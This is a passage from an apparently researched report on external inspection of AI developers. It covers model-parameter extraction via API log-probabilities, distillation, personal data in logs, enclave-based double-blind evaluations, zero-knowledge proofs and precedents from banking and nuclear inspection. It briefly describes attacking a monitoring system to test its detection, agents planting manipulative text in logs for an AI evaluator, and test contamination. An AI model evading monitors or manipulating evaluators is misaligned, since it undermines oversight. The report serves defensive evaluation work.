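| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden sizes were correct. For ada and babbage, the researchers also recovered the matrix *W* itself, apart from a *d* × *d* transformation that can't be determined from the scores. They deleted the data afterwards.

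The stolen layer was a small part of each model, and Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for it and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. But nobody had previously extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed language model, and two minor conveniences in an API made the attack possible. Finlayson and colleagues independently discovered the same weakness at about the same time.

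OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested defenses that included refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, since access to both made the attack about ten times cheaper. Hiding the log-probabilities altogether doesn't stop the attack, because an attacker can still adjust the bias on each token until that token becomes the model's top choice. The best version of this method needed about 3.7 queries for each score.

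For inspectors, the result matters most at the middle levels of access. Someone who can read all the activations doesn't need the trick, because they can see the hidden vector and its length, *d*. But a developer might grant access to log-probabilities believing that this keeps the architecture secret. In a standard dense model, the number of weights is very roughly 12 × (number of layers) × *d*², so an inspector who infers a width of 10,000 from the log-probabilities and hears an engineer mention 100 layers can estimate 120 billion weights. If the inspector also sees how much computation the training used, another rule of thumb gives the approximate amount of training data. The first formula doesn't work without further details for the many newer models that activate only some of their weights for each token.

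### Copying a model from its answers

A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without learning any of its weights. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA have accused companies based in China of doing this to American frontier models, as Townsend (2026) reports in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*. According to Anthropic's evidence, as summarised by The Next Web, three Chinese laboratories used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for some 16 million exchanges with Claude.

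If an inspector ran 30,000 tests, the transcripts would amount to less than a five-hundredth of that number. But each could be more valuable, because inspectors may see the raw reasoning that developers hide from customers. In October 2026 the security company Xint described a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning traces between models, and Townsend (2026) explains in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that this could have made distillation cheaper. So evaluation transcripts deserve protection even if they contain no code or obvious secrets. Still, a company that wants to distil a model would probably find it easier to open fraudulent accounts than to corrupt an inspector.

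### Personal data

If personal data leak, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the inspection. A user can't change a leaked diagnosis the way a company can replace a leaked key within minutes.

User conversations are the most obvious source of leaked personal data. Agent logs can be more revealing, because an agent sorting someone's inbox or repairing a client's database may copy whole emails and customer records into its log. Most of the people in those records have never used the agent and don't know the log exists. Training data can also contain personal details from public web pages and, depending on the developer's policies, from users' conversations.

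Keeping inspectors away from the training data doesn't fully protect the people in it. Models sometimes memorise passages and repeat them word for word, and an inspector with log-probabilities can check for this efficiently. A model picking digits at random would give the correct ten-digit phone number a probability of about one in ten billion. If the probability is near one after a person's name, the model has almost certainly memorised the number. Tlaie and Farrell include tests for leaked training data among the evaluations that outsiders should run, so an inspector may have to extract private text to show that customers could do the same.

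Staff messages can also expose employees' personal information. An inspector who needs to read a channel where engineers discussed an alarm might also find someone's reason for taking sick leave. Employees may feel unable to object when their employer opens the channel, so their agreement doesn't mean much.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all of this, because merely consulting a record about an identifiable person counts as processing it. The developer needs a legal basis for opening the record, which a statute ordering the inspection can provide. A voluntary inspection would more likely rely on "legitimate interests", which means showing that the inspector needs to read the records and that the interests of the people in them don't outweigh that need. Medical details require an additional justification from a narrower list that doesn't include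 legitimate interests. The developer must also open no more data than the purpose requires, and tell people which organisations, or kinds of organisation, receive their data.

Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on a controller's instructions. Treating the inspector as the developer's processor simplifies the paperwork, but an inspector who reads only what the developer instructs isn't very independent. An inspector who decides which logs to read, and why, looks more like a controller and takes on separate duties to the people whose data is in them. When the logs come from a business customer, the developer is often only a processor itself and may need that customer's permission to show them to anyone.

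Truly anonymous records fall outside the GDPR, which gives developers a strong reason to remove personal details before sharing them. This works well for a table of alarm scores but badly for a long agent log, where a job title, a town and a calendar entry may identify someone whose name never appears. Heavy editing can also remove the evidence the inspector needs. If an agent sent a patient's records to the wrong address, a log without the records or the address would show little of the mistake.

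### How secure developers are already

How much an inspector adds to these risks depends partly on how exposed the developer already is. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic that used a five-level scale for protecting model weights from RAND, an American research institute. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3 (SL-3). A company at that level can keep out criminal gangs but can't reliably stop skilled government hackers. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

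Anthropic objected that RAND had assessed it without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, and it is also a good argument for letting outsiders check. But Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 is consistent with RAND's assessments. According to Faisal, Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders, and state attackers who use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no frontier developer could meet that standard.

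In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to the newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap*. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* relays a former OpenAI researcher's account of two weaknesses that could have let a state steal weights. The company had left one of them unaddressed after it had been reported on internal Slack channels. Both accounts are second-hand, and companies have since put more effort into the problem. Constantin (2026) describes one such effort in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*.

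If a foreign government can already break into a developer's systems, it has less need to recruit an inspector. But a developer that can't stop a sophisticated insider also can't stop an inspector whom a government has recruited. Rosen's remedies include isolating systems from outside networks and restricting what employees can reach. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could slow model development. They would also make an inspector's work slower, though probably safer.

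### A few inspectors among thousands of staff

Employees already know most of what an inspector might learn. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report with some passages removed, it gave METR the full text, which it had also made available to its technical employees more broadly. Charnock and colleagues suggest that strict enough restrictions could make evaluators a smaller risk than employees in some respects.

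A small calculation shows why the number of people matters. All the inputs are invented. Suppose 3,000 employees know valuable secrets, each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking one in a given year, and a leak costs the company $50 million on average. The expected loss is the product of the three numbers:

3,000 × 0.001 × $50 million = $150 million a year

Six inspectors who are as risky as employees add $300,000, or 0.2 per cent, to the company's expected loss. If each inspector is ten times as likely to leak, they add $3 million. If their leaks also do five times as much damage, they add $15 million, or 10 per cent. Six inspectors would double the expected loss only if each were 500 times as risky as an employee.

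This calculation leaves out important differences between inspectors and departing employees. An employee who leaves for a rival usually stays there for a while, whereas an inspector might visit several rivals in a year, and a cooling-off period that covers only employment wouldn't prevent this. The inspector's organisation may also have weaker security than the developer, and if it keeps notes on four companies, one break-in exposes all four. The calculation misses this because it treats each inspector as a separate small risk.

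The figure of 3,000 may also be too high. Companies divide their secrets among teams, and an inspector who moves between teams could see a combination that few employees see. If only 100 employees knew a particular secret, six equally risky inspectors would add 6 per cent to the expected loss instead of 0.2 per cent. Tighter internal security therefore makes inspectors a larger share of the remaining risk, even if they are as careful as before. The average cost of $50 million is also a poor estimate for the theft of weights by a hostile state, which might happen very rarely but do far more damage, much of it to people outside the company.

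A few careful inspectors probably add little to the risk that algorithmic secrets leak. The risk of weights leaking depends much more on how the developer sets up inspectors' access than on the number of inspectors. Developers can reduce both risks with the kinds of physical and legal restrictions that other inspected industries use.

### The Mythos case

A leak in April 2026 came close to the one developers fear. On the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group from a private online forum began using it. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability and had offered it only to a limited set of organisations. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used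 that person's credentials. Details from an earlier data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI, helped the group find the model.

The group could use the model but was not reported to have obtained its weights. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's environment or affected Anthropic's own systems. The story's source said the group had avoided hacking tasks but could also access other unreleased models.

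The person with the credentials worked for a commercial supplier, not an independent inspector, but the method would work just as well with an inspector's account. It took a valid login and information about how Anthropic named or placed its models, which may have looked harmless when it first got out.

The case also shows that many outsiders already have some form of access. David Lindner, a security officer at the firm Contrast Security, told Fortune that thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use Mythos, which made a leak almost inevitable (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). Contractors are another large group. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes eleven months in which contractors used Anthropic's models without one of the company's main safeguards. Six embedded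 evaluators add little to these numbers, although they see much more sensitive material than most contractors do.

Charnock and colleagues discuss the risk to intellectual property at some length but give no example of an independent AI evaluator leaking a developer's secrets. This is only mildly reassuring, because they knew of just two embedded assessments. Even if neither led to a leak, that is statistically compatible with a leak rate as high as 78 per cent. A stolen file or a misused login leaves traces that someone may eventually find, but an inspector who half remembers an idea and lets it slip at another company probably leaves none. The leaks that are easiest to commit by accident are therefore also the least likely to be recorded.

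## Technical ways to test a model without exposing its code

Several techniques let an inspector test a model without seeing its code or weights, so the inspector can't leak them. The more ambitious techniques also keep the inspector's test secret from the developer.

The inspector needs to keep test questions secret from the developer because a model can score well by remembering the answers. A developer might train a model on the questions deliberately, but they can also get into the training data unnoticed. Xu and colleagues found strong evidence of such contamination in about half of the 31 models they examined, according to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026). An inspector who tests a model through an ordinary API shows the developer every question. The developer can promise not to keep them, but the inspector can't check. If the inspector asks for a copy of the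 model instead, the developer has to risk the weights leaking. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

Some test questions are also dangerous to reveal. For example, a government that tests whether a model could help someone build a weapon may reveal what it knows about that weapon. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both the developer and the evaluator need secrecy, and that current methods are especially poor at protecting the evaluator's secrets.

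### A secret test on a secret model

Suppose a government institute has 1,000 secret questions about pathogens, and a developer has a model whose weights it won't release. They want to learn only what share of the questions the model answers correctly. They could do this in five steps, which combine the protocol of Trask and colleagues with an earlier one from *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025).

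First, the developer publishes a hash, or fingerprint, of the model's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same fingerprint, so the developer can't swap the model later without anyone noticing. The institute also publishes a fingerprint of its questions, so it can't change the test after seeing the score. But a fingerprint only shows whether two files are identical, so the institute still has to trust that the developer fingerprinted the model it actually uses and not a safer one.

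Next, both sides read and approve the program that will put the questions to the model and score its answers. The developer checks that the program won't copy the weights into the results, and the institute checks that it won't send the questions to the developer. This is harder when the code that runs the model is secret. Trask and colleagues let the developer black out lines of its code if those lines use only operations from an agreed list, such as adding two arrays of numbers. Nothing on the list can send data over a network. Software checks that the hidden lines use only listed operations, so the institute learns that they can't pass on its questions, but doesn't learn what they compute. Both sides still have to trust that the list is sound and that they haven't overlooked a way to leak data in the lines they could read.

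One of them then starts a trusted execution environment, often called an enclave, which is a protected part of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or change. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data. This protection depends on the chip's design and on its manufacturer, which both sides have to trust not to help the operator.

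Before sending anything secret, each side asks for a hardware attestation, a signed statement from the chip about which code it is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software records the hash of the next layer before passing control to it. The chip signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into it, and the manufacturer's certificates let anyone confirm that the signature came from a genuine chip. Each side puts a new random number in its request, so the operator can't answer with an old statement. The statement also includes a public key that the enclave has just created, which both sides use to set up encrypted connections to the enclave.

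A hash of the software is useful only to someone who knows which software produces it. If the source code is public and always compiles to exactly the same file, the institute can compile it and compare the hashes. It can't do this for the lowest layers, because chip manufacturers keep their firmware closed. Attestation also can't show that the approved software is free of bugs.

Finally, the developer sends in the weights and the institute sends in its questions. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that this model, this program and these questions gave a score of, say, 31 per cent. It releases the score and shuts down. Anyone can check that the score is genuine, though they still have to trust the institute to choose questions that measure something worth knowing.

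Schnabl and colleagues add a further stage for the model's users. The developer also runs the public service in an enclave, which starts only if the weights match the fingerprint from the audit, so users know that the audited model produced their answers. But the developer has to run its whole service this way and needs a new audit after every update, because a tiny correction changes the fingerprint as much as a complete retraining does.

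### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The first trial across two organisations used no secret material. In 2024 OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, worked on it with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's models and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for UK AISI's test. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. Computing took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest preparing and approving the computation.

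Schnabl and colleagues ran a larger test with Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, which they compressed to four bits per weight. Their Amazon enclave had no GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs large models. It produced 1.84 tokens a second at a cost of $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while an ordinary GPU produced 202 tokens a second at $0.12. The enclave was 48 times as expensive mostly because it lacked a GPU, since the same number of processor cores produced only 2.04 tokens a second without an enclave. At the enclave's speed, 1,000 answers of 500 tokens each would take about three days and cost $29, which is slow but affordable for an audit.

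Enclaves that include GPUs have since removed most of this slowdown. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same machine with its protections on and off. With them on, a model with 229 billion weights ran about 1.5 per cent slower on four GPUs and about 3 per cent slower on eight. Poorly configured software increased the slowdown to 30 to 40 per cent. Training ran 10 to 13 per cent slower, so an inspector who wants to fine-tune a model inside an enclave should expect a larger slowdown than one who only asks it questions. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they measured only how much the protections slow the machine, not whether they keep it secure.

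Enclaves can handle models with billions of parameters, at least on one machine, though Tlaie and Farrell still called this unknown in March 2025. Asad and Grunseid's machine has eight GPUs with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, enough to hold a trillion weights at one byte per weight. Bigger models need several machines working together, which Trask and colleagues propose as the next step. The team behind the 2024 pilot warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in such a cluster might reveal something about the model.

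The first test with real secrets on both sides came in August 2026. Google DeepMind let AVERI, an audit research institute, and then Singapore's AI Safety Institute test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on a single GPU in Google's cloud. AVERI used questions that no model had ever processed, taken from the reserve of AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. These questions covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that neither evaluator could see the weights and Google DeepMind couldn't see the questions or the answers.

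In their technical report, Trask and colleagues are more careful about what AVERI had to take on trust:

- Google's software for running Gemini contained proprietary parts that would have taken too much work to replace, so AVERI couldn't inspect all of it or restrict it to an agreed list.
- Nobody outside Google could rebuild the enclave's operating system and get exactly the same file.
- Google's own service signed and verified the attestation.

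AVERI knew about the uninspected code and accepted the arrangement. Still, the questions it wanted to hide from Google were on Google's computers, and Google was the one confirming that they were hidden. The usual argument for enclaves is that the cloud company and the chip manufacturer are unlikely to conspire against a customer. That argument is weaker when the cloud company is also the one that isn't supposed to see the data. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), mentions none of this and states that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". It would be safer to say that Google could have seen them only by cheating deliberately. The pilot did make it very unlikely that the questions would get into Google's training data by accident, which may be the more common problem.

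The technical report shows that the method works on a commercial model. But it gives no scores, so readers can't learn from it how safe Gemini is. It also doesn't mention a public fingerprint of the weights, so customers can't use the report to check that they are getting the model AVERI tested.

The same technique could help protect personal data. MLCommons and Google Cloud now offer it to hospitals so that outsiders can test medical models on patients' records without seeing the records (Mitchell, 2026, *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests*). An inspector could in principle use it to count how often an agent had mishandled customers' records without reading them. NIST, the American standards agency, is working with OpenMined on such evaluations and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

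### Who holds the machine

Academic researchers have broken the enclaves of both Intel and AMD with a device that sits between the processor and its memory and records the traffic between them. The chips always encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way, so patterns in the traffic reveal information. SecurityWeek reports that the attack, called TEE.fail, can extract the keys that sign attestations. An attacker can then run an AI model with no protection while the attestation still looks valid. According to SC Media, the device uses cheap off-the-shelf parts, and neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue a fix.

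The attacker needs physical access to the machine. Most cloud customers have no reason to expect such an attack from their provider, but in an inspection, one of the two parties may control the site where the machine is kept. If the developer hosts the enclave, it could read the questions or forge the score, though its weights are no more exposed than before. If the inspector hosts it, the weights are at risk. The Gemini pilot ran in Google's own cloud and relied on Intel's TDX, one of the technologies that TEE.fail breaks. AVERI couldn't have ruled out an attack by Google by checking the attestation, though nothing suggests that one took place.

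The GPUs have also had security gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100, the GPU used in the Gemini pilot, encrypts data on its way from the processor but not in the GPU's own memory. The next generation encrypts that memory and the links between GPUs.

One defence is to repeat the test on enclaves from several manufacturers, so that a forger would have to break them all. Schnabl and colleagues note that this puts the weights and questions in several places, so breaking one enclave is enough to leak them. Defending against governments is even harder, and Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state.

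### Leaks through approved results

Even a perfect enclave releases whatever both sides agreed to release, and a malicious test program could hide secrets in that output. A score out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information (log₂ 1,001). A trillion one-byte weights contain 8 trillion bits, so leaking them through fake scores would take about 800 billion runs. But algorithmic secrets can be very small. For example, a hidden size of up to 16,384 takes only 14 bits, so two fake scores could reveal it. The developer therefore has to read the test program carefully even if it returns only a number.

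The more detailed the results an inspector receives, the more they can reveal about the model. If the program returns the scores for every possible next token, the attack that recovered the hidden sizes of OpenAI's models works just as well as it does through an API. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that users might extract parts of a model through prompts, which their protocol doesn't prevent. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them themselves. This surely made for a better evaluation than an automatic score, but it also let the answers leave the enclave.

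Information can leak to the developer as well. A developer that tests 100 slightly different models on the same secret questions learns which changes raise the score, and can keep the highest-scoring version, even if it scored well by chance, without seeing the questions. Trask and colleagues cite a finding that one leading company did something similar on the public ranking site Chatbot Arena, where it tried 27 private versions and then published the best result. An inspector can prevent this by limiting the number of runs, but an enclave enforces that limit only if the approved software includes it.

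Tlaie and Farrell suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that nobody can infer details of individual records. The noise barely changes an average over 10,000 conversations. But if the inspector is looking for a fault that occurred in only three of them, noise of a few counts could hide it. It could also make the inspector see a fault that never occurred.

### White-box tools and mock models

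White-box tools offered through an API don't necessarily need an enclave. The inspector writes a short program that might read the activations at layer 40, apply a probe for lying and return the probe's score. The developer's server runs the program on the real model and sends back the result. Tlaie and Farrell cite two existing tools, the National Deep Inference Fabric and NNsight, as evidence that the technology is available.

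The main design choice is what the server may return. In a model with a width of 10,000 that uses two bytes for each number, the activations at one layer take up 20 kilobytes per token, several thousand times as much as the token's text. A million tokens would yield 20 gigabytes, which might be quite useful to someone trying to imitate the model. The probe's score takes up only a few bytes per token, but an inspector who gets only scores can't look through the activations for something unexpected. Unless the server is in an enclave, the inspector also has to trust the developer to run the program on the right model, and the developer sees exactly what the inspector is looking for.

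Inspectors who can't experiment freely on the real model can write their tests using a mock model, which has the same inputs, outputs and commands but contains invented numbers. In Trask and colleagues' protocol, the inspector can download the developer's mock, use it to get the test program working, and then submit the program for approval. In return, the inspector can offer a mock version of the test, with harmless questions in the same format.

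A mock model helps inspectors find programming errors, but not learn about the real model. It is filled with invented numbers, so its activations are meaningless and an inspector can't use them to train a lie-detecting probe. The inspector has to train the probe on the real model inside the enclave, and if the probe fails, the inspector may see only a poor score and not know why.

### Proofs without special hardware

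A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. For example, it could show that a model with a certain fingerprint gave a certain answer to a question. The person checking the proof doesn't need to see the weights or trust a chip manufacturer.

Such proofs are practical because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. Suppose someone claims that *C* is the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, each with 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a trillion steps. A sceptic can instead choose a random list of 10,000 numbers, *r*, and check whether

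*A*(*B r*) = *C r*

This takes about 300 million steps. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime number of about two billion, a wrong *C* has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. Modern proof systems use related random checks on every operation in a model. They also replace the matrices with cryptographic commitments, which work like the fingerprints above, so the sceptic never needs to see *A*.

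South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, used zero-knowledge proofs to show that a model with private weights had achieved a stated result. Later work has applied such proofs to larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, and *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports proofs for models with up to 13 billion weights. Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presents one of the two newest systems, also called Sable, and describes the other, Anthropic's FlashProve, for comparison.

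| System | Model | What one proof covers | Time to produce it | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion weights | A test sequence of 512 tokens | About 131 seconds, plus time to commit to the weights | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens, including the whole reply | 92.5 seconds | No |
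| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | By default, one token after a passage of 1,024 | About 9 seconds each, in batches of 24 | Yes |

The times come from different hardware and cover different claims, so they can't be compared directly. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* judged that this kind of overhead blocked commercial use with the largest models, which is probably still true for a service with millions of users. An inspection is a much smaller job. At Sable's price of 6.4 cents per proof, 1,000 questions would cost $64 and take one GPU about 26 hours.

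Secrecy is a bigger problem than price. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of Sable's proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so he recommends Sable for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but its default proof shows only which single token the model would rank first. It can check every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard. Neither system hides the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to make the proof. Zero-knowledge proofs can therefore protect only the developer's secrets, and the inspector can use each secret question only once.

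The proof may also concern a slightly different model from the one customers use. Ordinary AI arithmetic rounds numbers in ways that depend on the hardware and on how many requests the system handles at once, so the same question can produce different answers. Solberg replaces this with exact whole-number arithmetic. The resulting model has the same first choice of token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in one standard text, and does nearly as well on two common tests. But if the developer serves the ordinary version to customers, the proof does not cover that exact model.

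A faster alternative is to check only samples of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI* describes a method in which the developer takes 5.8 milliseconds to commit to every activation, then reveals a few of them and the weights that produced them. The verifier needs about 12 milliseconds to check them. This method gives less certainty than a full proof, and each check reveals a few weights.

### A shared data centre and an automated evaluator

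Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that both sides trust not to leak what runs there. They intend it for rival governments, which might use it to rerun parts of each other's declared work, but a company and an inspector could use a smaller version. The two might jointly choose the hardware, cut its outside connections and monitor it. Nobody could then secretly attach a recording device to the memory, which would deal with the main weakness of enclaves.

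But the developer would have to move its model's weights to a new building, giving thieves one more place to steal them from. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" and say work on it needs to start early. For a company and a nonprofit, an enclave at a cloud provider that neither owns may be good enough.

They also suggest replacing the human inspector with an AI system that both sides trust. The developer could let it read everything, including source code, training records and agents' logs. The system could investigate anything odd, as a person would, then report a conclusion and be deleted along with everything it had learned. This could combine the secrecy of an enclave with much of the freedom of a human investigation. It would also suit logs that contain personal data, since no person would read them.

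Scher and Thiergart say this would require "favorable developments in AI technology", and the hard part is deciding which model to trust. A developer's own model might share the faults of the model it is examining. A rival's model would bring in another company's secret weights, although the enclave could protect those too. The developer or one of its agents might also put text in the logs that manipulates the evaluator. The evaluator's report could leak secrets as well, since a page of explanation could easily include one. Limiting the report to "yes" or "no" would reveal only one bit, but few regulators would want to delay a release because of a "no" that nobody is allowed to explain.

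### What still needs a person in the building

With most of these methods, inspectors have to think of their questions in advance. An inspector who notices something strange has to write another program and wait for both sides to approve it. In the 2024 pilot, everything except the computing took about 27 minutes. At that rate, 50 follow-up questions would take more than 22 hours, while an evaluator sitting with the engineers might ask that many in a day. Approval will get faster with practice, but in 2026 Trask and colleagues still found that the main bottleneck was legal agreements, code review and the coordination they require. This is a little disappointing, because *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) had presented OpenMined's tools as a way to avoid lengthy legal agreements.

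Enclaves are also a poor way to examine a company. They can show that a model gave certain answers, but not whether staff take alarms seriously. Probably no one would have thought to write a test beforehand for the monitoring flaw that METR found at Anthropic.

In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation for security reasons but called it "currently unfeasible" because of legal and political obstacles. They wrote that no international body had the power to inspect AI companies as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites, and that governments might treat foreign inspectors as spies. They recommended remote methods until such a body existed, but noted that companies could already invite evaluators on site.

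By October 2026 METR's staff were working inside Anthropic without a treaty or a new agency. The obstacles to inspections between rival states remain, but they didn't prevent this arrangement between an American company and an American nonprofit. Remote methods have also improved faster than Tlaie and Farrell could assume, and they work well alongside on-site evaluation. An evaluator on site can follow up on anything strange in the logs and use an enclave for questions that the developer mustn't see. The evaluator can also watch the machine, which is a fairly cheap defence against someone opening it to attach a recording device.

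## What inspection in other industries shows

Outsiders have inspected companies' secrets on company premises for decades. Charnock and colleagues list nuclear power, banking, meat production and drug manufacturing among the industries where on-site inspection is common, and Casper and colleagues note that legal safeguards for AI audits have precedents in other audited industries. An AI developer could quickly copy most of these industries' inspection rules, but it is harder to tell how well the rules have worked and whether they suit a product that changes every few weeks.

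### Banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the largest banks in the euro area and sends inspectors into them. Under the ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), a bank normally gets at least five working days' notice. The bank should give the inspectors a secure, lockable room with their own workstations, near the departments they are examining. Within the scope of the inspection, they can demand any document, take copies, question staff of any rank and hold meetings without the bank's contact person. They also get read-only access to the relevant computer systems, and must refuse permission to change anything even if the bank offers it.

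Read-only access would suit an AI inspector who reviews logs and alarm settings. It wouldn't have been enough for METR's work at Anthropic in March 2026, which involved attacking a monitoring system to see whether it would detect the attacks. An inspector who does that needs a realistic copy of the system, or the developer's permission to disturb part of the live one.

The ECB supervises competing banks, so it can't keep its inspectors away from a bank's competitors. It relies on a duty of secrecy that continues after inspectors leave their posts, and staff from outside firms sign individual confidentiality agreements. Inspectors also must not give advice or personal opinions, which makes it harder for them to pass one bank's methods to another as suggestions. A similar ban in AI would reduce such leaks, but it would also stop evaluators from telling engineers how to fix the problems they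 found.

A bank has two weeks to comment on a draft report, and the inspectors attach its comments and their own replies to the final version. The bank can object to a finding but can't remove it. Banks can accept this more easily because the report goes to them and their supervisors, not the public. Anthropic has the right to redact METR's report largely because METR publishes its findings.

The United States also restricts where bank examiners can work after they leave. The FDIC, which insures bank deposits, sets out its rule in *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners* (2005). The rule applies to its examiners who had lead responsibility for a bank for at least two of their last 12 months in the job. For a year after leaving, they can't take paid work from that bank or a company that controls it. Violators face a fine of up to $250,000, a ban from the industry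 for up to five years, or both. A banking trade association endorsed the proposed rule without asking for changes, according to another regulator, the OCC (2005).

Charnock and colleagues cite this law as a precedent for cooling-off periods, but it mainly stops examiners from going easy on a bank in the hope of a job there. They can still join one of the bank's competitors immediately. An AI developer that wants to protect its algorithmic secrets needs a broader restriction that also covers jobs with its competitors. That would be harder on evaluators, because competitors make up most of the other employers in their field.

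### Nuclear sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons. According to Charnock and colleagues, inspectors on a routine visit may go only to agreed "strategic points" within facilities the state has declared, and the state's representatives may accompany them. The state must also consent to each inspector, partly to protect industrial secrets.

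These limits work well for counting material at known places, but they can hide much of what happens elsewhere. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors regularly visited the declared parts of Iraq's Tuwaitha site while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings there. An AI developer could similarly let inspectors see the monitoring of its main coding agents but leave out a small research cluster that has no monitoring. Agreed inspection points therefore protect the public much better if inspectors can also check that the list is complete.

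A state can refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which is reasonable because it may suspect that one of them is a spy. But in 2023 Iran used this right to exclude several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. Because there are so few qualified AI evaluators, a developer that could reject individuals without giving a reason might exclude most of the people able to find its faults.

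### Source code in patent cases

In a patent dispute, one company's experts may need to read a competitor's source code to see whether it copies an invention. Under the rules of the federal court for Northern California, which Charnock and colleagues cite, the experts read it on a secured computer at the office of the other side's lawyers. The computer has no connection to the internet or other machines. They can't take electronic copies away, and the lawyers log every inspection.

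The court's model order can also include a "prosecution bar", which limits how experts can use what they remember. For two years after the case ends, people who saw the most sensitive material may not help write patent applications in the same field. They can keep working, but not on the task where the secret would be most useful. AI developers could adopt a similar rule that lets an evaluator inspect competitors but bars them from advising anyone on training methods for a year.

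The isolated computer used in patent cases is less useful for inspecting AI. A patent expert compares a fixed piece of code with a written claim, while an AI inspector usually wants to know what a live system is doing. The expert also works for the other side in a lawsuit and has little reason to become friendly with the company, so patent cases don't show how to keep an embedded evaluator independent.

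### The Huawei centre

The closest parallel to embedded AI evaluation is the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where specialists examined the source code of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The centre opened in November 2010 because Britain's phone networks used Huawei's products and the government wanted to manage the risk.

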